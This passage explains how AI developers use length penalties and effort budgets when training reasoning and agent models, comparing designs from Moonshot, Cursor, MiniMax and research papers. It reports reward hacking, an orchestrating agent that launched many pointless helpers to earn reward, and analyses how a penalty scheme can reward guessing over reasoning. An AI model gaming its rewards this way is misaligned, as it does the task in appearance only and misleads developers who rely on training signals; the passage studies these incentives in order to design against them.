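Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and found that it shortened output by 25 to 30 percent with a negligible effect on performance. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened answers to general science and knowledge questions. This test comes closer than the Composer and M2.5 results to isolating the effect of a length term, because it compared the same model before and after. The extra training could still have hidden a small loss in performance. Repeated verification, which Moonshot considers redundant, also declined substantially,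 but benchmarks like these would not detect the loss of a check that prevents a rare mistake.

When Moonshot trained K2.5 to direct groups of helper agents, it directly rewarded the main agent for launching them, because otherwise the agent tended to do everything itself. But the agent could then earn reward by launching many helpers without dividing the task sensibly. Moonshot therefore added a reward for helpers that finished their assigned work, and reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training. A time reward like MiniMax's needs this safeguard less, because pointless helpers don't make an attempt finish sooner.

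### Budgets for different levels of effort

Newer models often let users choose how much effort the model uses. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot, July 2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* explains how its three effort levels work. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and any answer over the token budget gets −1. Agent tasks use different rewards. Moonshot first trains a version with a generous budget, then lowers the budget for the other levels. It does this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and combines the resulting nine models into one.

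Scoring an overlong answer below a wrong one can reward guessing over further reasoning. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an overlong one −1. If further reasoning has a 30 percent chance of exceeding the budget and otherwise leads to a right answer 80 percent of the time, its average score is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.26. An immediate guess that is right 30 percent of the time scores higher, at 0.30. If an overlong answer scored 0, as it does under Toggle, further reasoning would average 0.56.

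Other developers vary the length penalty with the requested effort. Raschka reports that DeepSeek trained each reasoning mode of its V4 model with its own length penalty and context limit. Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model with a penalty per token that depends on an effort value between 0 and 1 in the prompt. NVIDIA used its lower-effort reasoning mode, with length-based adjustments to the reward, on about 2.5 percent of the reinforcement learning prompts for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These methods let the user decide how much accuracy to trade for speed, but the user then has to judge how hard the task is.

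### How commercial and research designs differ

Two research systems from October 2026 apply penalties differently. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) trains a coding agent with a penalty of up to 0.5 for a response longer than 2,048 tokens in any turn but the last, and a penalty of 0.5 for a tool error. It limits the combined penalty to 0.25 per turn, so a turn with both faults loses no more than a turn with only a tool error. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, penalizes idling, looping and reaching a cap only when the attempt fails, but penalizes repeated searches even when the answer is right.

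| Design | What it measures | Does it charge failures? | Does it spare long tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Tokens written and returned by tools, calls, turns | Apparently | Yes, further effort costs less |
| MiniMax-M2 | Time relative to a reference | Yes, by its formula | Yes, if the reference suits the task |
| Kimi K2 | Tokens per answer | Only over the budget | Only by type of task |
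| Kimi K2.5 (Toggle) | Tokens per answer | No | Yes, with a budget for each problem |
| Kimi K3, simple checkable tasks | Tokens per answer | Only over the budget | Partly, with a budget for each problem |
| Kim and colleagues | Tokens written | No | Partly, through a logarithm |
| *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* | Tokens written in each turn | Yes | Yes, extra turns are free |
| *Long-MDR* | Idling, loops, caps and repeated searches | Yes, more than successes | Yes, for successes |

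The designs differ most on parallel calls. Cursor and MiniMax encourage them, while *Long-MDR* sets the whole reward to zero if the agent makes more than one call in any round. A developer therefore can't copy a length reward without checking what the surrounding software allows.

Cursor reports no tendency to give up early, although it applies the length penalty to failed attempts, which could in theory encourage this. One reason may be that Cursor trained more often on harder tasks in the later stages, identifying them partly by the number of turns and thinking tokens they took. This gives the model more practice at long tasks while the penalty discourages unnecessary length.

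Most of the commercial designs try to avoid penalizing long tasks, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, the length penalty that lowered the search agent's accuracy by almost seven points shortened its output by 23 percent on easy questions and 16 percent on hard ones. One version of the proposed alternative, which trains the agent to match a teacher's token probabilities, shortened output by 39 percent on easy questions and only 1 percent on hard ones. Accuracy with this version was 29.60 percent, almost the same as without any length control. A gentler penalty might also have preserved accuracy, but the comparison suggests that where an agent shortens its output can matter more than how much it does so.
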